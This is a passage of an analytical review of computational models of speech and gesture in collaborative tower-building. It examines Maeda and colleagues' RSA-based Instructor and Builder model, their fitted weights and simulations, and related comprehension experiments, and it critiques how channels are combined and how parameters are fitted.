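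The share of time that Instructors spent on tower-level speech rose from 12% in the first repetition to 27% in the last (p = .015). They also directed the Builder block by block at first and named the tower near the end, but later they named it near the start. In the first repetition, 19 of the 20 Builders placed one block at a time on the grid, but by the last, 11 responded to these changes by putting the whole tower together before setting it down.

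Gestures didn't show the same shift; the proportion of time spent on block gestures and tower gestures didn't change significantly. In the two repetitions that the researchers coded, Instructors made 78 gestures for a whole tower, either holding their hands in its shape or tracing it in the air. When a gesture accompanied a tower's name, it usually came after the word, as if to explain it. Once a pair had established the name, the Instructor sometimes used it without a gesture.

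### Saying it, showing it, or both

Maeda and colleagues coded what each stretch of speech and gesture conveyed about shape, position and orientation, because a gesture rate doesn't show whether a gesture repeated the words or completed them. If the Instructor says "on the bottom half of the grid" and points there, the message is redundant. If the Instructor says "here" with the same gesture, the message is complementary, because the word is ambiguous without the gesture. "On the bottom half of the grid" with no gesture is language-only. The researchers measured the proportion of time in each category, leaving out stretches that conveyed nothing about the task. The three proportions add up to 100%, so the scheme has no category for a gesture that conveys something without speech.

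They give the starting level of redundancy and the changes from it, but not whether the changes are in percentage points or relative to the starting level. The table shows the level of redundancy at the last repetition under each reading.

| Information | Redundant in first repetition | Reported change | Last repetition, if percentage points | Last repetition, if relative | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
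| Block position | 81% | −17% | 64% | 67% | .085 |
| Block orientation | 84% | −13% | 71% | 73% | .20 |
| Tower position | 26% | +45% | 71% | 38% | .0009 |
| Tower orientation | 27% | +31% | 58% | 35% | .16 |

The two readings hardly differ for blocks, but for towers, redundancy became the usual practice under one reading and stayed in the minority under the other. The percentage-point reading seems more likely, since Maeda and colleagues also say that half of the Instructors used redundant messages in the last repetition.

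On either reading, people at first said and showed nearly everything about individual blocks. Later they sometimes replaced a precise phrase with something like "this way" and a gesture. That looks like people saving effort, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts, but neither block shift was statistically significant. With 20 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real change of this size or produced an apparent one by chance.

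The change for tower position is much stronger evidence. The p-values come from a permutation test, which shuffles the data 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. The tower position result, at .0009, would remain significant after correcting for several tests. However, it applies to the whole distribution over the three categories, not to redundancy alone.

Maeda and colleagues think Instructors used both speech and gesture to emphasise what had changed since the previous repetition, when the same tower stood somewhere else. That is plausible, and it would mean that people make more effort where a mistake is most likely. But the order of the instructions suggests a simpler explanation. In the first repetition, Instructors usually named the tower after explaining where each block went, so they didn't need to give its position again, and more than half of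 the tower-level instructions didn't mention it. In the last repetition, they named the tower first and still had to give its position. They may have conveyed it in both speech and gesture because that is how they had conveyed positions all along, as the 81% for blocks suggests.

If Instructors use redundancy to mark a change, they should drop it when a tower reappears in the same place, but if they are just giving a position for the first time in that message, they should keep it. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because every tower reappeared in a new combination of position and orientation.

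The coding is less reliable than in the online experiment. Two of the researchers coded the gestures together and discussed disagreements until they settled them, with a third available to decide. They explain that the hand-tracking data were too complex for the usual approach, in which people code separately and then measure how often they agree. But coders have to use judgement to decide whether "this way" is ambiguous or whether a turn of the wrist conveys orientation, and the researchers didn't measure how often someone else would have judged differently. They also coded only the first and last repetitions, so they can't tell whether redundancy shifted gradually or all at once after the first success.

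### Instructors who went separate ways

Individual Instructors changed in opposite directions, which the averages for blocks do not show. For block position, eight of the 20 Instructors moved from redundant messages to ambiguous words completed by gestures. Maeda and colleagues call them the Prefer H group, for hands. Four others, the Prefer U group (for utterances), moved towards speech alone and eventually stopped gesturing. The remaining eight fit neither description. The Prefer U group may have shifted to speech because their arms got tired, or because they had become familiar enough with the grid for words to be sufficient.

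For block orientation, eight Instructors again shifted towards ambiguous words accompanied by gestures, while five became more redundant. The researchers suggest that orientation takes less effort to show than position, because the hand can rotate in place but has to reach across the grid to indicate a position. This agrees with Fitts's law, in which difficulty increases with the distance the hand travels. But if reaching put people off, fewer Instructors should have come to rely on gesture for position than for orientation, and eight did in both cases.

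It is also unclear whether these are lasting preferences. Five Instructors belong to the Prefer H group for both position and orientation, but the Instructor in pair 11 moved towards speech alone for position and towards gesture for orientation. Each person contributed only three towers at the start and three at the end, and the researchers grouped people according to which way they had moved. Even if everyone varied at random, some would have moved each way. Coding the two middle repetitions would help, because a real preference should already appear there. This matters for the model because Maeda and colleagues fit its costs to these two groups.

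### What a listener gets from a gesture

Redundant gestures are worth the effort only if listeners use them. An eye-tracking experiment co-authored by Bangerter found that pointing can replace a description of where something is, and that listeners benefit from focusing their visual attention. Gestures that depict an action are harder to evaluate because they only roughly resemble what they stand for.

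Reimer and Werning (2023), in *Modelling the Integration of Co-Speech Gestures into Sentence Meaning Composition*, measured how much such a gesture adds to a sentence. In one of their 47 sets of German materials, a speaker on video makes either a cutting-out or a glazing gesture while saying that a child is baking cookies. Participants rated how likely the next sentence was to mention a cookie cutter or a brush. Other participants read the sentences without a video, with a specific verb, "cutting out" or "glazing", in place of the gesture. The table gives the average ratings out of 7.

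| Specific information from | Tool that fits | No specific verb or gesture | Tool that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written verb | 6.48 | 5.36 | 2.82 |
| A gesture on video | 5.99 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The gesture separated the two tools by 3.01 points, about four-fifths of the verb's 3.66. People could also recognise the gestures without sound. A third group rated how well different verbs described the silent videos, and gave the intended verb 5.22 out of 7 and the other tool's verb 2.38.

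The 0.80 difference between the groups' ratings in the middle column is puzzling because both groups received the same general sentence with no further clue. Reimer and Werning suggest that watching a video may take extra mental effort. Alternatively, viewers who had seen the speaker gesture in other trials may have noticed when she didn't and concluded that she had nothing specific to convey. That would be a Gricean inference from what she could have done. If this explanation is right, leaving out a gesture also conveys information, and a model of speech and gesture can't treat language-only instructions as though the speaker had been unable to gesture.

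Reimer and Werning used the ratings to test two models based on Bayes' rule:

P(tool | gesture, verb) ∝ P(gesture | tool, verb) × P(tool | verb)

They approximated the logarithm of this rule with a linear regression. One predictor was how well people recognised the gesture as the intended verb. Another was 1 if the tool was made for that action and 0 if it wasn't. The third represented the prior, P(tool | verb). One model used the ratings from the people who read the sentences for this prior, and the other used a measure of how often the verb and the noun occur together in German texts. The model with human ratings explained 84% of the variation in the video ratings, and the one with text statistics explained 80%.

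These figures support Bayesian reasoning less than they appear to. The averages and spreads in the data imply that the predictor for whether the tool fits would explain about 78% of the variation by itself. The prior is also odd, because it measures how likely people found the tool after reading the verb that the gesture was supposed to convey. A viewer who hears only that the child is baking doesn't have that information yet. A better test would start from the ratings for the general sentence and predict how far the gesture moves them. The two models differ only in their prior, so comparing them shows that people's judgements predict better than word counts, but doesn't test Bayes' rule against any other way of combining speech and gesture.

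### How "this" and "that" direct attention

Words like "this" and "that" may help the listener know where to look, even in a complementary message, where the gesture seems to pick out the object by itself. Woensdregt, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2022) modelled this in *Language universals rely on social cognition*, with a speaker and a listener on opposite sides of a table that holds four objects. "This" fits an object better the closer it is to the speaker, and "that" fits it better the further away it is. The listener tends to look first at the objects that best fit the word. The speaker chooses the word that should lead the listener to the right object in the fewest looks.

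Like RSA, the model adds a pragmatic listener and a pragmatic speaker, and both choose by softmax. But it minimises the listener's search time, whereas the basic RSA equation subtracts the speaker's own effort.

The researchers first compared two versions of the word meanings, one based only on distance from the speaker and one that also takes into account distance from the listener. Spanish is thought to work the second way, with *ese* meaning roughly "far from me but close to you". They showed drawings of the table to 50 speakers each of English, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, who chose a word to ask for one of the objects. At most settings of the model's parameters, the speaker-only version fitted English and Italian better, and the version that included the listener fitted Portuguese and Spanish better.

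Another 200 people saw drawings in which the listener was sometimes looking at the wrong object. If he was looking too close to the speaker, she might say "that" to send his gaze further out, even if the object she wanted wasn't far away. To model this, Woensdregt and colleagues made "that" better suited to objects further from the speaker than the one he was looking at, and "this" better suited to nearer ones. The change improved the model's fit to the Portuguese data at 999 of 1,064 parameter settings and to the Spanish data at 982 of 1,065.

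It helped at only 489 of 1,072 settings for English and 532 of 1,077 for Italian. Where it did help, the margin was very large, so the evidence is mixed. For languages with only two such words, the two versions made almost the same predictions on most trials, and Woensdregt and colleagues planned a further experiment with more trials that could distinguish them. Participants chose words for a drawing, with no real listener whose gaze they could follow and no chance to point.

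If English speakers do use "this" and "that" to redirect attention, the words in a complementary message are more informative than the coding by Maeda and colleagues suggests. "This one" could prompt the Builder to look nearer before the Instructor's finger settles on a block. The Instructors in their study had little opportunity to use the words this way, because they couldn't see where the Builder was looking.

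## The speaker and listener equations extended to speech and gesture

Maeda and colleagues extended RSA to cover both the choice between speech and gesture and the gradual move to naming whole towers. Their Instructor plans a sequence of messages instead of a single word, and each message can combine speech with a gesture.

### A tower as a list of symbols

The model writes each tower as a short program, a list of symbols that the Builder carries out in order. R, G and B stand for placing a red, green or blue block. Nine more symbols stand for positions, from P1,1 at the top left to P3,3 at the bottom right. The real grid had only two rows and two columns, so the nine positions are its four corners, its four halves and the middle. In this notation, a C-shaped tower on the left takes six symbols:

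G P2,1 R P3,1 G P2,1

Five more symbols stand for the three towers and two sub-towers. With the symbol for the whole C, the same program takes two symbols, one for the tower and one for where it goes. The model has no symbol for orientation, so it can't represent a turn of the wrist that means "this way", although Instructors in the experiment often said and showed how a block should lie.

Each symbol is one step of the instruction. For each step, the Instructor chooses an utterance and sometimes a gesture, at these costs:

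| Step | Speech | Gesture |
|---|---|---|
| A block | "place a red block" (0.4) | None available |
| A position | "on the top left of the grid" (0.7) or "here" (0.1) | Pointing (0.6) |
| A tower or sub-tower | "place a ... tower" (0.4) | Showing the shape (0.6) |

Each spoken word adds 0.1 to an instruction's cost. The speaker fills the gap in "place a ... tower" with one of five arbitrary names, and at the start neither partner knows which name the other uses for which piece.

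*Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions* (McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) presented an earlier model, for written instructions, that also explained where the tower symbols come from. Its simulated builders start with a library of basic commands and can add a new symbol for any group of steps that keeps recurring. The probability of a library is multiplied by exp(−*w*) for each symbol in it, and by exp(−1) for each symbol needed to write out the towers seen so far. Adding a symbol therefore makes the library more probable once it has saved more than *w* symbols. If it saves four each time the tower appears, one appearance is enough at *w* = 3.2, but three are needed at *w* = 9.6.

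Maeda and colleagues instead supply the five larger symbols in advance, and their simulated Instructor works through a prepared list of programs, from block-by-block directions to the whole tower. They acknowledge that the model doesn't explain how people acquire such abstractions.

### The Instructor's utility

The Instructor scores a sequence of messages M for a program T by

U(M; T) = β_i · Σ ln P_B0(t_s | m_s) − β_u(r) · Σ C_u(u_s) − β_h(r) · Σ C_h(h_s)

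The sums run over the steps *s*. At each step, t_s is the symbol she wants to convey and m_s is her message, which consists of an utterance u_s and a gesture h_s. B0 is a literal Builder, the counterpart of L0. C_u and C_h are the costs of speech and gesture, and C_h is zero at a step without a gesture. She chooses each sequence with probability proportional to exp(U).

The three weights set how much the speaker cares about being understood (β_i), the effort of speaking (β_u) and the effort of gesturing (β_h). The weight β_i acts as a rationality parameter that applies only to informativeness. It is the exponent on the literal Builder's probability of getting the step right, and its value is 10 in the simulations of speech and gesture.

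McCarthy and colleagues used a simpler utility with a single weight β between 0 and 1:

U = (1 − β) · Σ ln P_L(t_s | u) − β · (number of steps in the program)

This can explain why someone would switch to a shorter program, but it has no separate penalty for gestures. Their meanings are also either true or false, so a redundant gesture can add nothing.

The *r* in β_u(r) and β_h(r) is the repetition number, so the modeller can give the Instructor different weights at the start and at the end. This is how the model represents people who come to prefer speech or gesture. The equation doesn't include the reason for the change, so someone whose arm gets tired and someone who has found that words are enough could have the same weights.

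To make redundancy useful, Maeda and colleagues take graded meanings from Degen and colleagues and multiply the two channels:

fit(m, t) = fit(u, t) · fit(h, t)

Each fit works like the value of an adjective in that model, with a reliability of x_u for speech and x_h for gestures. The exception is "here", which fits all nine positions equally and gives each a probability of 1/9. The literal Builder's probability for each symbol is proportional to the combined fit.

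### One step over nine positions

Suppose the Instructor wants a block at the top left. The illustrative calculations below use the values that Maeda and colleagues obtained by fitting the model to the first repetition, x_u = 0.87 and x_h = 0.62, and assume that the literal Builder's probabilities sum to one over the nine positions.

| Message | Fit with the top left | Fit with each other position | Total over nine | Probability of the top left |
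|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full phrase | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.91 | 0.46 |
| Pointing alone | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.66 | 0.17 |
| Full phrase and pointing | 0.539 | 0.049 | 0.935 | 0.58 |
| "Here" and pointing | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.407 | 0.17 |

Pointing alone does little better than a blind guess, which would be right one time in nine. These values describe what the Instructor seems to assume when she chooses a message, and they are poor estimates of how often real Builders made mistakes. With a probability of 0.46 for each of three positions and 0.77 for each of three colours, a Builder would get all six steps of a spoken block-by-block program right only 4% of the time, but in the experiment 74% of messages succeeded even in the first repetition.

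The model also treats all wrong positions alike. If a speaker points at the top left square, the model treats the gesture as equally compatible with the square beside it and the one diagonally opposite, whereas real pointing errors mostly land near the target.

Adding the gesture to the full phrase raises the log-probability by ln(0.58/0.46), or about 0.24, which adds 2.37 units of utility at β_i = 10. With the fitted β_h of 9.23, the gesture increases total utility only if its cost is below 2.37 ÷ 9.23, or about 0.26. But pointing has a cost of 0.6, which subtracts 5.54 units, so the Instructor should prefer the phrase alone by about 24 to 1. In the data used to fit these values, however, real Instructors gave block positions redundantly 81% of the time in the first repetition.

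A different assumption about the alternatives wouldn't remove the discrepancy. A second signal helps more when there are more wrong positions, but even with an unlimited number, adding the gesture would be worthwhile only if its cost were below about 0.53. Setting the cost of gestures to zero would raise redundant messages to only about 50%, because "here" plus pointing would become attractive too. The program used for the published fit presumably calculates costs or probabilities in a way the printed equations don't show.

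"Here" plus pointing saves six words compared with the full phrase, which is worth 0.6 · β_u, and spends 0.6 · β_h on the gesture. It also lowers the Builder's chance of finding the position from 0.46 to 0.17, which at β_i = 10 costs 9.89 units. The short message therefore wins when

0.6 · β_u − 0.6 · β_h > 9.89, or β_u − β_h > 16.5

The table applies this to the fitted weights for the first repetition and for the two groups of Instructors in the last repetition. The Prefer U group moved towards speech alone, and the Prefer H group moved towards vague words with gestures.

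| | First repetition | Prefer U, last repetition | Prefer H, last repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_u | 20.25 | 6.17 | 21.01 |
| β_h | 9.23 | 10.15 | 3.09 |
| β_u − β_h | 11.0 | −4.0 | 17.9 |
| Effort of pointing, in words | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Full phrase alone | 93% | 98% | 20% |
| Full phrase and pointing | 4% | 2% | 33% |
| "Here" and pointing | 3% | Under 0.1% | 47% |

The equations correctly predict the direction of the differences between the two groups. For a Prefer H Instructor, pointing takes about as much effort as saying one word, so she often replaces seven words with one word and a gesture. For a Prefer U Instructor, pointing takes as much effort as saying ten words. However, the equations wrongly predict that instructions in the first repetition are close to pure speech.

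The result for the Prefer H group is also fragile. "On the middle of the grid" is one word shorter than "on the top left of the grid", and at this group's weights one word changes the odds by a factor of about eight. As a result, the Instructor again favours the full phrase over "here" plus pointing for the middle position. Real people seem unlikely to care that much about one word.

A gesture adds more to a vague phrase than to a clear one. Pointing raises the log-probability by 0.42 after "here", compared with 0.24 after the full phrase. If the phrase were almost perfectly reliable, with x_u at 0.99, the gain would shrink to 0.03. Computer models trained on recorded human dialogue show a similar pattern. In *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026), gesture information improved the models' predictions of what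 a speaker meant in exactly the stretches of speech where those predictions were least certain.

The RSA model of pointing in *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) sets the cost of pointing to zero, on the grounds that it is small in real life. In the paper's motivating example, a young hunter sees a broken stick but realises that it is a trace of their prey only when an experienced companion points to it. The gesture gives him no new observation. Jiang and colleagues measure its value by how much better the pointer expects the other person to fare after seeing it, whereas Maeda and colleagues use the probability that the Builder recovers the right symbol. Ignoring cost is reasonable when the only choice is whether to point, but a model of an Instructor deciding between a gesture and six more words needs a cost for each.

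### Multiplying or averaging the two channels

The literal Builder multiplies the evidence from speech and gesture. The pragmatic Builder, who reasons about why the Instructor chose her message, averages it instead:

P(m | t, ℓ) = γ · P(u | t, ℓ) + (1 − γ) · P(h | t, ℓ)

Here ℓ is a possible lexicon, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to speech. He then averages over the lexicons he considers possible, weighting each by its probability.

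The two rules can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a short red block, a tall red block and a tall green block are on the table. The Instructor says "the red one" and holds her hands apart to show a tall block. Her words fit both red blocks equally well, and her gesture fits both tall blocks equally well.

| Block | Likelihood from speech | Likelihood from gesture | Multiplied, then scaled to add up to one | Averaged at γ = 0.5 |
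|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short red | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tall red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Tall green | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Averaging leaves three candidates instead of the one that multiplying leaves. Changing γ doesn't help, because it only shifts probability between the short red block and the tall green one, and the tall red block stays at 0.50.

Multiplying follows from Bayes' rule if the words and the gesture are independent given the intended block. They can't be strictly independent, since an Instructor often says "here" because she is about to point, but this causes no error as long as "here" fits every position equally. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. If the Instructor misreads the picture of the tower, she will name and point at the wrong position, and a Builder who treats the words and the gesture as independent evidence will be too confident.

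Averaging makes sense when only one channel carries the message and the Builder can't tell which. For example, the Instructor's hand might be pointing, or it might only be marking the rhythm of her speech. The Builder should then keep any candidate that either channel supports. Averaging can also describe a Builder who uses one channel at a time, if the modeller wants to know the Builder's overall success across many messages.

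Maeda and colleagues suggest estimating γ with eye-tracking, by checking whether Builders look at the gestures. But a Builder who watches the Instructor's hands can still hear her, so it would be more natural to have him multiply the speech and gesture terms when he is watching and use speech alone when he isn't. If he watches half the time, his probability for the tall red block averages 0.75, since it is 1 when he watches and 0.50 when he doesn't.

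Averaging also removes the benefit of redundancy. Maeda and colleagues assume that when the words are clear, the gesture has the same meaning and yields the same probabilities. The average of two identical sets of probabilities is the same set, so the pragmatic Builder, who interprets the Instructor's message, learns nothing from the gesture. The Instructor adds the gesture because it would help the literal Builder, whose probability rises from 0.46 to 0.58 in the example.

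When the Instructor says "here" while pointing clearly, averaging makes the Builder less likely to identify the right position than the gesture alone would. If a very clear pointing gesture gives the right position a probability of 0.90 and "here" gives it 1/9, the average at γ = 0.5 is 0.51.

With graded meanings, multiplication still works when speech and gesture contradict each other, so averaging is not needed as a safeguard. True-or-false meanings would give zero everywhere when a phrase for one position is multiplied by a gesture for another. With the fitted graded values, if the Instructor says "top left" but points to the top right, multiplying gives 0.44 to the position she named, 0.11 to the one she pointed at and about 0.07 to each of the rest. That seems sensible when speech is the more reliable channel.

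Experiments on comprehension mostly favour multiplying. Sekine, Sowden and Kita (2015), in *The development of the ability to semantically integrate information in speech*, used materials with the same structure as the three blocks. An actor said in Japanese that someone was throwing, while moving both hands as if throwing a large ball. Viewers chose among four photographs: a boy throwing a basketball (matching both channels), a boy throwing a baseball (matching only the words), a boy opening a door (matching only the gesture) and an unrelated scene. Most of the 18 adults made no errors. Five-year-olds also did better with both channels than with the better of the two alone, which someone using only one channel at a time could not do. Three-year-olds showed no such gain from the videos and leaned towards the words, but another group of three-year-olds combined the channels when an experimenter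 performed in front of them.

Bremner and Leonards (2016), in *Iconic Gestures for Robot Avatars, Recognition and Integration with Speech*, found a similar result with 22 adults. Participants heard phrases such as "I paid" and saw gestures such as signing a cheque, performed by a person on video or by a small humanoid robot that copied a person's movements. They picked the photograph that matched both channels 49% of the time from speech alone, 39% from gesture alone and 82% from the two together. A weighted average of the two single-channel scores could not exceed 49%. Multiplying would give 100% if both channels were perfectly clear, so the observed 82% is closer to that prediction than to any average.

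In these materials each channel was clear and simply left two options open. Thompson and Massaro (1994), in *Children's Integration of Speech and Pointing Gestures in Comprehension*, varied how clear each one was. Children aged four and nine heard a word somewhere on a scale between two object names and saw a pointing gesture aimed somewhere between a ball and a doll. The researchers compared models in which children use one channel on each trial with the fuzzy logical model of perception, which evaluates the channels separately and then multiplies them. With two objects, its rule is

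P(ball) = a · b ÷ (a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b))

where *a* and *b* are how well the word and the gesture fit the ball. This is the literal Builder's calculation with two candidates instead of nine. The fuzzy logical model described both age groups best. Speech had much more influence than gesture, and gesture influenced the older children more.

Under this rule, an unclear signal does little harm. *How is the McGurk effect modulated by Cued Speech* describes how a source influences perception less the more ambiguous it is. If the word favours the ball at 0.8 and the gesture is completely ambiguous at 0.5, multiplying leaves the answer at 0.8, while an equal average lowers it to 0.65. If both favour the ball at 0.8, multiplying gives 0.94, while averaging gives 0.8.

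These studies suggest that the pragmatic Builder should multiply by default, but they tested attentive listeners with a few fixed options, so they don't rule out averaging for a distracted Builder. Neither multiplying nor averaging covers every combination of speech and gesture, because both start from separate meanings. According to *Interactionally Embedded Gestalt Principles of Multimodal Human Communication*, gestures and facial signals can fuse with speech into a meaning that none of them has alone. This limitation probably matters more for irony or attitude than for where to put a block.

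### Learning what a tower's name means

Each agent begins by considering all 120 lexicons for the five larger pieces equally likely. After a successful exchange that uses a tower symbol, the Builder updates his beliefs about the Instructor's lexicon:

ln P(ℓ | M) = ln P(ℓ) + Σ ln P(m_s | t_s, ℓ)

The Instructor does the same for the Builder's lexicon, using P(t_s | m_s, ℓ), the probability that the Builder would choose these pieces after hearing her message. Both then rescale their probabilities to add up to one. This update is Bayes' rule in logarithms, and it works like the learning model of Hawkins and colleagues. Agents in that model can also learn from misunderstandings, but Maeda and colleagues describe the update only for exchanges in which the agents have reached agreement.

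The rule for combining channels also matters here. In the earlier example, one use of "gate" raised the Builder's belief that the word meant the arch from 0.20 to 0.63. Now suppose that the Instructor also makes an arbitrary hand sign for the arch, and that the same lexicon governs both signals. The sign has a likelihood of 0.62 under the lexicons that pair it with the arch and 0.38 under the others.

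| How the Builder treats the hand sign | Belief that "gate" means the arch after one use |
|---|---|
| Multiplies it with the name | 0.73 |
| Assumes that it matches the name exactly, then averages | 0.63 |
| Averages its own likelihoods with those of the name | 0.42 |

With plain averaging, a gesture that agrees with the name makes the name harder to learn, which it should not do. Assuming that clear speech and gesture yield the same probabilities prevents this, but also makes the gesture useless for learning. Only the multiplying rule gives Instructors a reason to show a tower's shape as well as name it.

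### Assumptions behind the equations

The model assumes that every gesture aligns with its utterance in timing and meaning. Real gestures for whole towers, however, usually came after the name, and in a quick series of instructions the Builder might connect a late gesture with the next step. *A Formal Analysis of Multimodal Referring Strategies Under Common Ground* (2020) instead tests alignment by checking whether the speech and gesture go together and whether they refer to the same thing. In the experiments reviewed in *The Role of Iconic Gestures in Speech Comprehension*, people generally responded faster and more accurately when speech and gesture matched. Maeda and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment could make a sensible Instructor look irrational to the Builder.

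Both agents also agree from the start on the symbols for blocks and positions. This assumption is fairly safe in this experiment because the headset showed the Builder the Instructor's hands from her own point of view. It would be less safe for two people on opposite sides of a table, for whom "top left" could mean opposite corners. *PACE* (2024), which presents a model in which both agents learn their messages by interacting, criticises McCarthy and colleagues for fixing the meanings of messages before anyone has used them. The criticism fits the basic commands better than the tower names, because although McCarthy and colleagues supplied the list of possible names, their Instructor starts out unsure what each one means to the Builder.

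Under the uniform prior over lexicons, "C" is as likely to name the L-shaped tower as the C-shaped one. Maeda and colleagues chose this prior to see how the model behaves in an extreme case, but it exaggerates the risk of using an obvious name. TREE had no obvious name, but the prior gives the model no reason to treat it differently from the other towers.

Maeda and colleagues set the gesture costs by hand, at 0.6 for every pointing gesture and every shape. The exact value matters little because the cost always appears multiplied by β_h, so a change in one can be offset by a change in the other. Giving every gesture the same cost is a stronger assumption. Van der Sluis and Krahmer used Fitts's law for the cost of pointing, and under that law pointing to a far corner should cost more than pointing to a near one. Maeda and colleagues also expect costs to depend on grid size and on how long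 someone has been gesturing. With a single cost for all gestures, the model can only represent fatigue as a change in the Instructor's preferences.

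## What simulations of gesturing agents show

A simulation can show that a model's equations can produce a pattern seen in people. How far this supports the model depends on what other patterns the equations could have produced. Maeda and colleagues ran two simulations of their Instructor and Builder, one to study how programs get shorter and the other to study how Instructors divide a message between speech and gesture.

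### Shorter programs over four repetitions

In the first simulation, the agents built towers over four repetitions, as people had in the lab, but each tower kept the same position and orientation throughout. The researchers gave informativeness a low weight (β_i = 0.3), put no penalty on gestures (β_h = 0) and tried speech weights (β_u) of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. They averaged program length over 100 runs. A program of six symbols directs the Builder block by block, while one of two symbols gives only the tower and its position. At all three speech weights, programs shortened from six symbols towards two, much as people's instructions had shortened.

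The simulation would have failed if the Builder's uncertainty about names had outweighed the saving in words, because the Instructor would have kept to six symbols. The chosen weights made this unlikely. Directing a C-shaped tower block by block takes 33 words and naming it takes 11, so the name saves 22 words, or 2.2 units of cost. At first the Builder has a one in five chance of understanding the name, which lowers the Instructor's utility by 0.3 × ln 5, or 0.48. The table shows how often she would choose the short program over the long one, assuming that these were her only options, that she described positions in full, and that the Builder always understood directions for blocks and positions.

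| Speech weight | Value of the 22 words saved | Short program, name unknown | Short program, name known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 43% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 65% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 2.20 | 85% | 90% |

At two of the three weights, the Instructor prefers the name before the Builder has learned anything about it. The Builder's learning raises that preference by only 5 to 12 percentage points. Most of the shortening in this example comes from the short program becoming available, which the prepared list of programs guarantees.

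The simulation shows that the parts of the model work together, and that agents who begin without shared names can come to use them. It is weaker evidence about why people shorten their instructions, because an Instructor who simply tried a shorter program after each success, without tracking the Builder's lexicon, would produce the same downward trend. Maeda and colleagues didn't simulate this alternative, and they compared only the direction of the change with the human data, not its speed. Keeping the towers in place also removed the part of the task that real Instructors still had to explain in the last repetition.

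### Weights that fit two groups of Instructors

The second simulation concerns only the positions of single blocks. Maeda and colleagues used three sets of observed proportions of redundant, complementary and language-only messages: one from the first repetition, one from the last repetition for Instructors who had moved towards speech alone, and one from the last repetition for Instructors who had moved towards vague words with gestures. For each set, they searched for the weights that minimised the cross-entropy, −Σ p(observed) · ln p(predicted), which is lowest when the predictions equal the observations.

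The researchers fixed β_i at 10 and let β_u and β_h vary between 0 and 40. They also fitted the reliabilities of speech and gesture for the first repetition and kept those values for the last. In the group that came to prefer speech, the main change was that the speech weight fell from 20.25 to 6.17. In the group that came to prefer gesture, the main change was that the gesture weight fell from 9.23 to 3.09, while the speech weight rose slightly. The researchers ran 200 simulations with each set of weights and obtained proportions close to the observed ones.

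This match is weak evidence, because the model could have matched almost any result. Three proportions that add up to one contain only two independent numbers. The first fit had four adjustable parameters for those two numbers, and each later fit had two. With the reliabilities fixed, the printed equations make each ratio depend on a single weight:

ln(redundant ÷ language-only) = 2.37 − 0.6 · β_h

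ln(complementary ÷ redundant) = 0.6 · β_u − 12.26

The value of adding a pointing gesture to a full phrase is 2.37, and the value lost when "here" replaces the phrase is 12.26. One can calculate the two weights from any two ratios, and the table lists them for three invented groups of Instructors.

| Redundant | Complementary | Language-only | Speech weight | Gesture weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
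| 80% | 10% | 10% | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 21.1 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 25.2 | 3.9 |

All these weights lie within the range the researchers searched. The equations would fail to fit only extreme groups, such as one that used redundant messages more than about 11 times as often as language-only ones. Even if the published program differs from the printed equations in some detail, a model with two free weights would rarely fail to fit two numbers.

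The way the researchers formed the groups further weakens the match. They sorted Instructors by how their messages had changed, so the group that had moved towards speech alone was almost bound to yield a lower speech weight or a higher gesture weight. The simulation also starts both groups from the same first-repetition weights, so a group that was unusual from the beginning would appear to have changed. It omits the eight Instructors who belonged to neither group.

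The Instructors who came to prefer gesture also moved from redundant to complementary messages, which Maeda and colleagues attribute to the lower gesture weight. But both kinds of message contain the same pointing gesture at the same cost, so the gesture weight cancels out of the ratio between them. Lowering it from 9.23 to 3.09 makes both kinds about 40 times as likely relative to speech alone. In the printed equations, only the speech weight can change the ratio of complementary to redundant messages, and its small rise increases that ratio by a factor of just 1.6.

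It is also unclear whether one set of weights could produce both results. With the weights fitted to the first repetition, naming the C-shaped tower has about 52 more units of utility than giving instructions block by block, even if the Builder has never heard the name. The Instructor would therefore switch to the name at the first opportunity, whereas people mixed the two kinds of instruction.

### What a held-out test would need

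To test the model properly, researchers would have to estimate the weights from some of the data and predict the rest with those weights unchanged. They could code the two middle repetitions, fit each Instructor's weights to the first three repetitions and predict the fourth. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a simple rule, such as assuming that each Instructor will repeat the proportions of the third repetition.

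Changing the cost of a gesture would be a harder test. If a larger grid doubled the cost of pointing from 0.6 to 1.2, the printed equations predict that language-only messages would rise from 20% to 61% for the group that came to prefer gesture. They also predict that complementary messages would remain 1.4 times as common as redundant ones, and an experiment could contradict either prediction.

### Pointing to improve what someone does

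In the 2021 model by Jiang and colleagues, someone points to improve another person's actions rather than to convey a symbol. The model calculates how that person will act using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model in artificial intelligence for planning without full knowledge of the situation.

An agent in a POMDP can't see the true state of the world, so it keeps a belief *b*, which gives a probability to each possible state *s*. When it takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, it updates the belief:

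b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum over the old states predicts where the action leads. The factor in front of the sum then gives more weight to new states that explain the observation well. This is Bayes' rule again, with the prediction as the prior. The agent chooses its actions for their long-run expected reward, which includes the value of what it might learn along the way. It may therefore accept a penalty for a step whose only benefit is information about what to do next.

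The person who points (the signaller) predicts what the receiver will do from the receiver's belief, but she judges the outcome by her own belief:

V(b_R) = Σ P(a | b_R) · EU(a | b_S)

U(u) = V(b_R after u) − V(b_R before u)

P(u | b_S) ∝ exp(α · [U(u) − C(u)])

Here b_R is the receiver's belief, b_S is the signaller's belief, and EU is the expected utility of an action. The last line is the usual softmax choice rule, with the cost of pointing set to zero.

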